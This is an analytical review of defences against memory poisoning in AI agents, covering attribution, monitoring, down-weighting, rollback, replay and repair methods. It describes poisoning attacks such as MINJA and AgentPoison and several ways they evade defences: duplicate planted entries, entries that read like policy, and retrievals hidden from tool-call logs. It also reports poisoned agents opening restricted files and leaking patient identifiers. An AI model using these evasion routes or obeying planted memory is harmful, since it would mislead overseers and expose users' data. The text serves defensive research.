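RAGForensics traces a wrong answer to the documents behind it by using a language model to spot texts that push that answer. This method fails when the harmful entry reads like ordinary company policy. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted such entries in a memory shared by three agents that write financial and health reports. The entries led the agents to include customer or patient numbers that the rules forbade, and RAGForensics identified none of the entries in 25 test cases. *memorywire* (2026) reports a similar failure for filters that look for injected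 commands and leaked secrets. When used to clean a store with 30 planted entries, the filters scored 0.036 on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

Diagnosing failures from activity logs can also point to the wrong cause. Ahad and colleagues tested three log-reading methods on 64 failures caused by planted entries. One method wrongly attributed every failure to the model, another did so half the time, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. An operator who trusted the first method would retrain the model and leave the planted entry in memory. The paper's abstract mentions only that method.

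A more direct approach is to take an entry out, run the agent again and see whether the harm stops.

### MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, turned this test into a method for auditing a memory after an attack. It starts from one or more harmful events, each consisting of a request q, the harmful output y and the entries that the agent retrieved. It then works like this:

1. MemAudit runs the agent again on the same request with one retrieved entry missing, and checks whether the output is still harmful. The search also runs again, so another entry may take the missing one's place.
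2. It repeats this for every retrieved entry and every harmful event, and adds up the results for each entry.
3. It compares each entry in the whole store with its neighbours, meaning entries on similar subjects, and scores how strongly they contradict each other.
4. It combines the two scores, ranks the entries and deletes those at the top.

MemAudit deletes nothing until it has analysed all the events, so the order of the reports makes no difference. The operator still has to decide how many of the top entries to delete.

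For a single event, the influence of entry m is

I(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

where y₋ₘ is the output without m, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The contradiction score is

C(m) = Σⱼ w(m, mⱼ) · sim(m, mⱼ)

The sum runs over m's neighbours. Here sim is the similarity between two entries, and w is the degree of contradiction that a small language model finds between them. After putting both scores on a common scale, MemAudit calculates

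S(m) = 0.6 · I(m) + 0.4 · C(m)

### An example with three entries

Suppose the agent retrieved three entries before a fraudulent booking. Entry A is a planted claim that all company trips go through the fraudulent agency. Entry B names the real agency, and entry C records that the real agency handled a trip in March. B and C agree, and both contradict A.

With invented numbers, let w · sim be 0.72 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. Dividing each contradiction score by the largest one gives:

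| Entry | Influence | Contradiction | Contradiction, scaled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted | 1 | 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: names the real agency | 0 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| C: March trip | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

MemAudit would correctly delete A first. But B, which is true, also gets a fairly high contradiction score because a contradiction counts against both entries. A scores higher only because it contradicts two entries.

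Now suppose the attacker planted a fourth entry, D, which repeats A in other words. If MemAudit removes either A or D, the agent reads the other and still books through the fraudulent agency. Both therefore have an influence of 0, and only the contradictions are left to rank the entries. B now contradicts two entries and scores 1.44, while A and D score 1.20 each and C scores 0.96. After scaling and weighting, the final scores are 0.40 for B, 0.33 each for A and D, and 0.27 for C, so MemAudit would delete B, the true entry, first.

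Removing entries in pairs would catch A and D, but a store of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, and an attacker could plant a third copy. Testing only the entries the agent retrieved takes much less computation, though the next search may bring up further copies.

Yang and colleagues found that a single planted entry can also lead to duplicates. They identified the original poisoned entries, including older ones that the attacker's session had changed, by comparing memory snapshots from before and after that session. An operator who knew the date of the attack could do the same, but the comparison would not find later copies.

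### How well MemAudit worked

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary requests. In the question-answering test, the planted records made the agent shift its multiple-choice answers whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping test, they steered toothbrush requests to one brand, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought the product. Planted records made up 20% of the memory in the first test and 15% in the second.

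The table compares MemAudit with three simpler ways of choosing the same number of entries to delete. All figures are attack success rates:

| Test and model | Before | Random entries | Most often retrieved | Most contradictory | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 67% | 58% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 52% | 58% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 70% | 73% | 77% | 10% |
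| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0% |

All three models date from 2024 and were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026.

Neither of MemAudit's scores was enough on its own to reliably stop the attack. With only the influence score, the attack still succeeded 28% to 34% of the time on questions and 46% to 48% in the shopping test. With only the contradiction score, it succeeded 32% to 49% of the time on questions and 45% to 50% in the shopping test.

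The results also depended heavily on setting the weight to 0.6. For GPT-4o on questions, the attack success rate was 34% with a weight of 0.4, 0% with 0.6 and 29% with 0.8, and the other tests had a similar dip. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tests they used for their main results, so 0.6 may not be the best choice for another memory.

MemAudit stopped working when planted records became more common:

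| Share of planted records | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions, 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Questions, 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping, 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping, 24% | 86.7% | 80% | 86.7% |

(The paper gives both 10% and 0% for DeepSeek-V3 on questions at the 20% level, without explaining the difference.) Tan and colleagues' explanation is that planted records begin to support one another, as in the example with A and D, so removing one has little effect and the records no longer look unusual. For such cases, the researchers suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory.

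Few real memories would have a fifth of their entries poisoned, but the overall share may matter less than the number of planted entries on one subject. For example, a memory with 5,000 entries could hold only two about hotel agencies, both planted.

### Stopping at the first culprit

Ahad and colleagues developed a similar test for their reporting agents. It removes entries one at a time, starting with those retrieved most often, and reruns the agents several times after each removal. It treats the first entry whose removal stops the harm in most reruns as the cause. The test needs no contradiction score, so it can also find an entry that reads like legitimate policy.

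In one of the 25 attack cases, the harm didn't recur when the researchers reran the agents. The method found the cause in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, the agents kept writing patient identifiers after the planted entry was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the model, which they say picked up the pattern from medical vocabulary in earlier outputs. But the memory also stores those outputs, so the harm may have spread to other entries.

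The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but the procedure stops before removing anything if it finds no harm, so these cases don't show how often it would flag the wrong entry after real harm. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread the harm over several entries. They suggest searching through combinations of entries but did not test this.

### What the log has to record

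Replay is easier if a log lists the entries the agent read. Without such a log, MemAudit has to repeat the original search, which may return different entries if the memory has since changed.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies monitors that receive only the agent's tool calls. Such a monitor can detect that memory influenced an action only if reading the memory produces a logged event. This is guaranteed for every attack only if every possible path from the stored text to the action includes a logged read.

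Many agents don't meet this condition. Hermes, for example, loads its memory without a tool call, though OpenClaw's memory searches would appear in such a log. In a version of MINJA on GPT-4.1, Leong found a logged read of the planted record in all 80 successful attacks where the agent used a search tool. There was no such read in any of the 141 successful attacks where the surrounding software put the record into the prompt.

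A logged read doesn't prove that the agent used what it read. An agent may look up a meeting time and then send an e-mail to an address it got elsewhere. Leong's detector treated looking something up before sending an e-mail as a sign of attack, but harmless agents do this too. Across 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the detector raised false alarms in 24.7% of sessions when the lookup was optional and 57.6% when it was required.

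Suppose one session in 100 is an attack. With the lower false-alarm rate and a detector that catches 98% of attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.247 × 0.99) ≈ 3.9%

That is about 25 false alarms for each real one.

An earlier version of the paper recommended using the pattern as a pre-filter and then checking whether the e-mail was going outside the company. Leong later withdrew this advice. In a new test, the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to outsiders, and the two checks together still flagged 58.

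Logging is better used to help investigators after an incident. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already has separate event types for retrieval and memory operations. To let investigators replay the incident, the log should also identify each entry that reached the prompt and keep the original request. In Leong's tests, a planted record that usually came first in the search results caused harm in all 60 trials about meeting follow-ups but none of the 60 about compliance reports. Replaying the wrong kind of task could therefore make the harmful entry look harmless.

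### Weakening suspicious entries

MemAudit can't start until someone notices the harm. In October 2026, Liu, Liang and colleagues published *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, which describes DREAM, a method that doesn't need anyone to report harm. DREAM gives each memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the memory's similarity score by that weight. A suspicious memory gradually drops in the search results but stays in the store.

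In each round, DREAM adds a little random noise to every embedding and measures how stable the embedding is. If a memory's stability is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average, its suspicion score s rises. Otherwise, s halves. DREAM also keeps a usefulness score c, which depends on whether tasks succeed when the agent retrieves the memory. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

With the settings for a health-records agent, a memory that passes the stability test and has c above 0.5 recovers:

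w ← w + 0.6 · (1 − w)

Any other memory loses weight:

w ← w · exp(−λ), where λ = 0.4 · (1 + 10s) · (1 − c)

For example, a planted memory with w = 1, s = 0.5 and c = 0.2 has λ = 0.4 × 6 × 0.8 = 1.92. Its weight falls to 0.15 in one round, and a similarity of 0.86 then counts as 0.13. If the memory later met both conditions for recovery, its weight would rise to 0.66, 0.86 and then 0.95 over three rounds.

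It isn't clear why the noise test should reveal false content. When random noise affects hundreds of dimensions, the similarity between the old and new embeddings depends mostly on the embedding's length. Liu and colleagues combine three measures of stability, but one is an exponential of another and so adds no information. The threshold is also relative, so if the stability scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of memories fall below it even when none is planted.

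The reported results are nevertheless strong. Liu and colleagues tested two attacks on a health-records agent with two sets of patient data, and on an agent that answers general-knowledge questions. Each cell gives the rate without a defence and then with DREAM:

| Attack and task | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy | Claude Haiku 4.5: attack success | Claude Haiku 4.5: accuracy |
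|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU records | 100% → 2% | 71% → 85% | 63% → 4% | 46% → 75% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III records | 100% → 0% | 55% → 62% | 38% → 0% | 38% → 57% |
| AgentPoison, questions | 60% → 0% | 26% → 61% | 80% → 3% | 28% → 47% |
| MINJA, eICU records | 91% → 2% | 70% → 77% | 63% → 0% | 54% → 63% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III records | 63% → 0% | 44% → 49% | 67% → 0% | 44% → 48% |
| MINJA, questions | 91% → 12% | 29% → 58% | 46% → 3% | 22% → 62% |

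DREAM also uses fairly little time and few tokens because its stability test doesn't call a language model. Ten requests took 178 seconds and 46,484 tokens, compared with about 380 seconds and 74,666 tokens for A-MemGuard, a defence that compares the reasoning each memory leads to.

Small changes to the settings could make DREAM fail. In the AgentPoison test on eICU records, Liu and colleagues varied the 0.4 in the formula for λ. The attack succeeded 2% of the time at 0.6, 99% at 0.7 and 0.8, and about 1% at 0.9. A higher value should weaken memories faster, so the update rule doesn't explain this jump. An operator would have to test the settings on their own agent, which would require known attacks.

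Liu and colleagues also concede that an attacker who knew about the stability test could try to write memories that pass it. They consider this unlikely because the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the defence, but attackers can now read about the method in the published paper.

### The price of a wrong verdict

A genuine entry that MemAudit deletes by mistake is lost unless someone kept a copy. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they report only attack success rates, not how many genuine entries MemAudit deleted or how well the agent then performed on unrelated tasks.

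Weakening may be less safe than it looks. The text survives and its weight can recover, but only if the memory's usefulness score is above 0.5. That score changes only when the agent retrieves the memory, which may never happen if DREAM has pushed a true memory far down the search results.

As written, the rule also weakens memories that pass the stability test but have a low usefulness score. With s = 0 and c = 0, a memory keeps only 2% of its weight after ten rounds. This could affect a note about Alice's severe allergy, which is important but rarely comes up. A planted memory can also earn credit if the task appears to succeed, for example when the agent completes a booking with a fraudulent agency.

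Deletion protects better than weakening when an entry has been correctly judged harmful. A weakened entry can still reach the prompt if the search has few other entries to return, and another program that ignores the weights will treat it like any other entry. Deletion is therefore better when replay clearly identifies an entry that could trigger a payment. Weakening makes more sense when the only evidence is an unusual embedding, as long as someone reviews the weakened entries.

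Some harmful entries also contain true information. One might contain Alice's correct door code and an instruction to use the fraudulent agency. Deleting the entry loses the code, and weakening it makes both parts harder to find. In *memorywire*'s tests, no automatic method could remove such instructions without destroying the true fact, so its recovery tool sets these entries aside for a person to review.

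## Spring 2026: rollback, replay and repair

Deleting or weakening a harmful entry leaves in place the summaries, facts and skills that the agent has since written from it. The simplest way to remove them all is to roll the memory back to an earlier snapshot, a saved copy of the whole store, but this also removes everything legitimate that the agent has learned since.

Researchers had rarely studied recovery. Of the works Ding and colleagues classified, none from before 2025 offered any form of rollback, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did. They found none that reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that defences had concentrated on the retrieval step and that tests rarely covered how prevention, containment and recovery work together.

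### Choosing the restore point

Suppose Alice's assistant saves a nightly snapshot of its memory, and a poisoned hotel guide plants a false claim about her preferred agency:

| Date | What happens | That night's snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Ordinary use | Clean |
| 3 May | The assistant reads the guide and saves the claim | Contains the claim |
| 10 May | It repeats the claim in a summary | Contains the claim and the summary |
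| 20 May | It pays the fraudulent agency for a room | Also contains a record of the booking |
| 2 June | Alice notices | Contains all three |

The latest snapshot from before Alice noticed the false claim is dated 1 June, but it already contains the claim. The last clean snapshot is from 2 May, so she loses a month of memories by restoring it. Because the restore point must predate the infection, more is lost the longer the infection goes unnoticed. Attacks designed to lie dormant therefore increase the loss.

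An investigator who finds the summary first might date the infection too late and restore the snapshot from 9 May, which still contains the original claim. The investigator also has to remove the guide before the assistant resumes work, or the assistant may read it and save the claim again.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo et al., 2026) takes a snapshot after every write to memory, so an operator can restore the memory as it was just before a bad write. This uses a lot of storage. If every write adds one entry and each snapshot holds the full memory, 1,000 writes produce snapshots with 500,500 entries in total. Restoring a snapshot also deletes all later ones. This removes the snapshots that contain the bad write, but an operator who goes back too far can't go forward again without a separate copy.

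Users can also ask ChronoMem in ordinary language to undo something, and a search over short descriptions of each change picks the version to restore. The search chose the right version for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on MemoryAgentBench, a test in which an agent's memory changes over many turns. It came within two versions for 31.2% and 58.0%, respectively. After an attack, a near miss can be serious, because a version one write too late still contains the planted entry. A version one write too early loses only one more memory, so the earlier version is the safer choice when an operator is unsure.

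Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain point is a poor substitute for restoring the memory to that point. On LoCoMo questions about an earlier state, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.3% for overlap with the correct answers when it had only such an instruction, and 36.1% with ChronoMem. Ordinary retrieval without a rollback scored 28.9%, so most of ChronoMem's advantage over the instruction alone came from simply giving the model relevant text.

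Restoring the snapshot from 2 May would also bring back an old door code that Alice had the assistant delete on 15 May. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback as

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

Mₜ is the current memory, t₀ is the restore point, and L is the part of the memory in active use. Pₜ applies today's deletions and access rules to the old state. The restored memory should therefore match the memory of 2 May, minus the door code and anything Alice is no longer allowed to see. The record of deletions has to stay outside the memory being restored, or the rollback will erase it too.

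### Emails and payments

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, rollback of such outside effects is even rarer than rollback of internal records or half-finished tasks.

A rollback can cause a second payment. The memory from 2 May has no record of the booking on 20 May, so if the task is still open, the assistant may book the room again. An agent also tends to word a request slightly differently the second time, so the payment service may treat it as new. Ding and colleagues point to a safer design, in which the software records each irreversible action and its result outside the restored memory. When the agent reaches that step again, the software returns the recorded result without sending another request.

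### Undoing only what came from the bad input

A snapshot sacrifices a month of good entries because of one bad document. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, tries to remove only what came from that document. The software links every item it stores to its inputs in a provenance graph, which runs from user messages and tool results to the memories written from them. Once someone has identified a bad input, recovery works like this:

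1. The software follows the graph from the bad input and revokes every memory entry and summary that descends from it.
2. It finds the memory-writing steps that used the bad input or anything revoked.
3. It runs those steps again, leaving out the revoked inputs or using clean replacements from earlier replays.
4. If it can't safely repair a step this way, it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything after it.

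The fourth step is needed when the bad input changed what the agent did as well as what it wrote. For example, an agent may have opened a file only because of an instruction in a poisoned note. Leaving the note out of the replay doesn't remove what the agent read in that file.

Lin and colleagues cite a test in which an agent learned new skills from old ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful originals restored little of the agent's lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well restored more, but not all of it.

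Uyar gives an argument that the repaired memory no longer depends on the bad input, provided that four assumptions hold:

- **Tracked storage:** everything that carries over between sessions passes through stored items that the software tracks. A chat history kept by some other program would break this.
- **Complete provenance:** the graph records every input to every item.
- **All bad inputs marked:** the operator has marked every bad input. Marking a few harmless ones as well doesn't affect the guarantee.
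- **Deterministic replay:** running a writing step again on the same inputs gives the same result.

Language models often break the last assumption, since they can word a summary differently each time. Even so, a model that no longer reads the attacker's text can't copy it. Marking every bad input is harder, because MemAudit and similar methods can miss one, and everything written from it would then survive the repair.

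### The travel-policy case

Uyar demonstrates the method on an assistant that answers travel questions from a folder of files, using a small open model, qwen2.5:14b. In the first session, the assistant read a reference file with a planted instruction to consult a restricted file about reimbursements. It saved a note pointing to the restricted file, along with a harmless fact about contractors' reimbursement tier. In the second session, the note led it to open the restricted file.

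The operator then marked the reading of the reference file as bad. Without repair, the assistant opened the restricted file again in the third session. With selective replay, the software revoked four stored items and reran two memory-writing steps. The assistant then consulted the public travel policy, and in the fourth session it still remembered the contractor tier, which it needed to answer a question about hotel limits.

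The two replays preserved the useful fact. The assistant had written it down alongside the poisoned note, so revocation alone would probably have removed both.

### Nine calls or seventeen

A broader test used eight chains of four sessions each and two kinds of memory. One kind kept separate entries and retrieved them when needed. The other kept a rolling summary, which the agent rewrote as it went along. "Memory kept" is the share of last-session questions that the agent answered correctly from harmless information it had saved earlier:

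| Method | Attack still works | Memory kept | Model calls, separate entries | Model calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the bad input | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Clear the whole memory | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke descendants without replay | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Rollback does well here because it restores a checkpoint and then replays everything after it, rather than only restoring a snapshot. The replay lets the agent recover later memories but requires more model calls.

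Doing nothing took eight calls, presumably for the sessions that followed, so selective replay added about one call for the repair itself and rollback added nine. Uyar understates the saving by describing it as a drop from 17 calls to nine.

With rolling summaries, the software saved no work. Each summary builds on the one before, so a bad input in the first session affects every later summary. The software classified a partial replay as unsafe and fell back to rollback.

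The table comes from a very small and artificial test. A rule-based program replaced the language model to make every run repeatable, and the call counts are only a rough guide to what a real agent would need. Deleting the bad input also left no useful memory, so the test provides little evidence about the common case in which an operator deletes one document and everything else survives.

Uyar ran the real model on only two of the eight chains, three times each with and without repair. The attack persisted in all six unrepaired runs and none of the six repaired ones, and the repaired agents kept the facts they needed. Runs with rolling summaries were less stable. Every test specified which input was bad, usually a single file, so the results show how well the software repairs memory when the bad input has already been correctly identified.

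### Withdrawing everything first

While Uyar's software repairs a memory, the agent might still use items that have not yet been repaired. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) proposed withdrawing every affected item before any repair begins. The method also handles legitimate changes, such as a deleted preference, a corrected fact or a tool that has moved to a new interface.

MemoRepair follows the provenance graph from the changed source and withdraws every item it reaches. It then checks whether it can rebuild each item from sources that are still valid. For example, it can rerun a cached calculation or have a model write a new summary. It leaves an item withdrawn if too much of the item's source material is gone.

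Each rebuilt item has to pass checks before the agent can use it. Checking only the item's format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only its task performance gave a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks let through no stale items in this test, although an item could still fail in situations the checks don't cover. An item also stays withdrawn if it depends on another item whose repair failed.

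Skipping the initial withdrawal cut the repair time to 52% of its usual length, but the agent could then use every stale item until the repair finished. For a memory that can trigger payments, the longer interruption seems worth it.

### Deciding what to rebuild

Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth. MemoRepair gives each repairable item i a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and chooses xᵢ = 1 to rebuild it or xᵢ = 0 to leave it withdrawn. It maximises

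Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

subject to

xᵢ ≤ vᵢ

xᵢ ≤ xⱼ for every item j that i needs

xᵢ ∈ {0, 1}

Here λ sets how heavily cost counts against value, and vᵢ is 1 if the software can carry out the repair and 0 otherwise. The second constraint means MemoRepair can't rebuild an item without also rebuilding the affected items it depends on.

Suppose a company corrects its travel policy, and the agent's memory holds three items that came from the old version. The agent wrote a summary of the policy, and then used the summary to write a booking procedure and a cached answer about parking. All three are repairable. With invented values and costs, and λ = 0.3, they look like this:

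| Item | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: policy summary | Only the new policy | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| B: booking procedure | A | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| C: parking answer | A | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |

Three items allow eight combinations, but three of these include B or C without A, which the constraints forbid. The other five score as follows:

- Nothing: 0
- A: −1
- A and B: −1 + 2 = 1
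- A and C: −1 − 0.5 = −1.5
- All three: −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5

MemoRepair would rebuild the summary and the booking procedure but leave the parking answer withdrawn, so the agent would have to look it up again if someone asked about parking. A simpler rule that evaluated each item separately would leave out the summary because it scores −1, and would then have to leave out the valuable booking procedure too.

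Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 40 items have about a trillion. Zhao and colleagues instead use a standard algorithm called minimum cut, which treats the items as junctions in a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a source to each item with a positive score, and its width equals that score. Another runs from each item with a negative score to a drain, and its width equals the item's loss. Pipes too wide to cut run from each item to the items it needs. The algorithm stops all flow from the source to the drain by cutting pipes with the smallest possible total width.

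In the example, the source feeds B through a pipe of width 2, B leads to A, and A drains through a pipe of width 1. The smallest cut is through A's drain. This leaves A and B connected to the source, so MemoRepair rebuilds both. Their combined score is the total positive score minus the width of the cut pipe, or 2 − 1 = 1, the same as before.

The method finds the exact best choice for a given λ. If the operator sets a fixed budget instead, the task becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is much harder to solve in general.

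### What MemoRepair's zero means

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair and six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, on deletions, corrections and tool changes. The records came from ToolBench, a set of tasks that use online tools, and MemoryArena, a set of long tasks that depend on memory. Exposure, the share of affected items that the agent could still use afterwards, was 69.8% to 94.3% in the existing systems and 0% with MemoRepair. In the existing systems, 92.4% to 99.7% of later actions relied on outdated information.

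The figures for the existing systems are a worrying finding, but MemoRepair's 0% follows from the definitions. MemoRepair withdraws every item that the provenance graph connects to the changed source, and exposure measures how many of those items remain in use, so it must be zero if the graph is complete. Withdrawing everything and repairing nothing would also score zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the 0% is a guarantee of the method.

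A more informative test deleted some of the graph's links at random:

| Links missing | Affected items still usable |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

Small gaps do so much damage because one missing link hides everything beyond it. If an item sits at the end of a chain of 19 links and each has a 1% chance of being missing, the chance that the chain is broken is

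1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%

This is close to the measured figure, and the same calculation gives about 62% when 5% of the links are missing. Zhao and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, but losing one link in 100 leaves a sixth of the bad items in service, which may be too many for an operator. Recording every possible input would close such gaps, but each deletion would then affect many more harmless items.

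### How much comes back

MemoRepair's more meaningful results concern what it managed to rebuild. The table compares it with attempting every possible repair. The percentages are shares of the items for which MemoRepair had a repair method, so the share of all withdrawn items that returned may be lower still:

| Test and change | Returned when repairing everything | Returned by MemoRepair | MemoRepair's cost (repairing everything = 1) |
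|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool change | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

MemoRepair achieved 91% to 94% of what was possible with 57% to 76% of the resources. But even at best, more than half of the items stayed withdrawn. Deletion was the worst case because many items can't be rebuilt without the deleted source, whereas a correction supplies a replacement.

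It isn't clear how much the rebuilt items help an agent. MemoRepair improved the paper's task score by only 0.2 to 1.4 points out of 100 compared with withdrawing everything and repairing nothing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that score from the affected items each task used, not from whether the task was completed. An item with no valid replacement gets a full penalty, and a stale item still in use gets half. For a small memory that the agent can easily rebuild, withdrawing everything may be good enough.

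Some agents also store skills as small sets of trained weights. Withdrawing the related text doesn't change those weights, so MemoRepair alone scored only 12.5% on a measure of how well such a skill suppressed the withdrawn material. Adding a method that adjusts the weights raised the score to 86.4%.

### When a repaired failure comes back

MemoRepair withdraws an item even if other good evidence supports it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method meant to keep such items. The method traces the effects of a bad memory through the agent's claims, plans, tool calls and later memories. It keeps an affected item if at least one unaffected source supports it, and replays only the steps needed to correct the final answer.

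Requiring only one source is a weak test, because a plan that sets both a destination and a budget can be kept on evidence for the destination alone. The method also accepts any memory that nobody has identified as faulty. If an attacker plants two entries that agree and the audit finds only one, the other can count as independent support for anything the agent derived from both.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faulty memories were poisoned, outdated, taken from another user or distorted by a summary. After each repair, they checked whether the agent now gave the right answer. For the cases that passed, they started a fresh session with the repaired memory and asked again. The fourth column below combines the two checks:

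| Method | Right answer after repair | Of these, wrong again when asked later | Right both times | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| A model judges what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Selective replay | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Replay of almost every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

The paper emphasises the 85.3% immediate recovery rate, the highest among the methods it compares. The fourth column matters more for a memory that the agent will keep using, and selective replay does worse there than asking a model what to repair. Replaying almost everything gives the most lasting repair but takes about four times as many model calls as selective replay.

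Outdated memories were the hardest to fix permanently. Of the outdated-memory cases that selective replay corrected, 78.1% failed again in the later session, so a correct answer straight after a repair is weak evidence that the outdated information is gone. The low threshold for support doesn't seem to be the main cause, because removing the support check left the overall rate of repeat failures almost unchanged, at 26.5%.

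The test also provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories. Of 143 memories that might have needed withdrawal, the method found outside support for 141 and withdrew none. Nearly all of the repair to the stored memory consisted of deleting entries the researchers had already identified as faulty and rerunning the steps that produced them.

In a second test of 50 longer tasks, most with several poisoned memories, selective replay corrected 68.0% of the answers, and only 5.9% of those failed again. The rate of repeat failures therefore depends heavily on the kind of fault. Both tests repeated the last request only once, but a real agent would keep writing new memories from the repaired ones. Lin and colleagues propose following repaired agents through later updates to see whether faults return, and comparing the resources needed for repair with those needed to reread the current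 sources.

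## June 2026: what deletion does inside a vector index

Most of the repairs described so far rely on a delete command. In many vector indexes, that command performs only a soft deletion, which leaves the embedding in the index file. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) read these embeddings from the file and turned some into readable text. This is a serious problem for private data, but for poisoned or outdated text, it usually matters more whether the deleted text comes back.

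### Why removing a vector is hard

Comparing a query with every stored embedding takes too long in a large collection, so most vector databases use an index called Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW). It is a layered graph in which each embedding is a point with links to a few dozen similar points. A search starts at an entry point and keeps moving to the linked point closest to the query until it can't get any closer. It begins in the upper layers, where long links cover distance quickly, and finishes in the bottom layer, where the links are short. On the blog softwaredoug (2026), Doug Turnbull compares this to using a street map, where a driver first heads for the right state and looks for the street later.

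Removing a point also removes the routes through it. If B is the only point with a link to C, removing B leaves C in the file, but searches can no longer reach it. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes how such unreachable points appear when a new record takes a deleted record's place in an index. An administrator who deletes a planted text could therefore make a genuine one impossible to find.

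The obvious repair, linking every point that led to B to every point B led to, can create far more links than the neighbours have room for. If B had 32 links in and 32 out, there would be 1,024 possible new links. Finding the incoming links is also slow. According to *MERIT* (2026), inserting a point mostly takes one search, while deleting one properly can require a scan of the whole graph.

Relinking doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *FreshDiskANN* (2021), researchers deleted a random 5% of a million vectors and reinserted them, 20 times over. The data was the same after every cycle, but searches found fewer and fewer of the true nearest neighbours, with or without relinking.

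Most engines therefore use soft deletion. If F is the set of marked records, a search for query q among points P with links N returns

R = SEARCH(q, P, N) ∖ F

If the search finds ten records and three are marked as deleted, the user gets seven. In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) compared marking with removing points outright and with rebuilding the whole index. They repeatedly replaced 100,000 vectors in an index of 500,000. Marking was the fastest way to delete, but search accuracy fell with each round. To keep the true nearest neighbour among the ten results for 84% of queries, they could mark only one batch before having to rebuild. When they removed points without repairing the graph, accuracy levelled off at about 82%.

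Soft deletion, which only marks points as deleted, did better in *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025). When researchers deleted 80% of the points and added no new ones, it kept accuracy 5 to 10 percentage points above the paper's own removal method, though searches were slower and used more memory. Soft deletion is therefore a reasonable choice for search quality.

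### Reading deleted vectors from the file

An embedding can remain in the index file after searches stop returning it, and deleting it from that file doesn't delete it from replicas or backups.

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested the index file. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three systems and tried to delete 500:

| System | Response to the deletion | Evidence that the vectors survived |
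|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | Lookups returned nothing, and the folder stayed the same size | The researchers read all 500 from the index, almost identical to the originals |
| FAISS, HNSW index | An error saying that the function was not implemented | All 5,000 were still readable |
| Weaviate 1.26.6 | Lookups returned nothing | Disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB |

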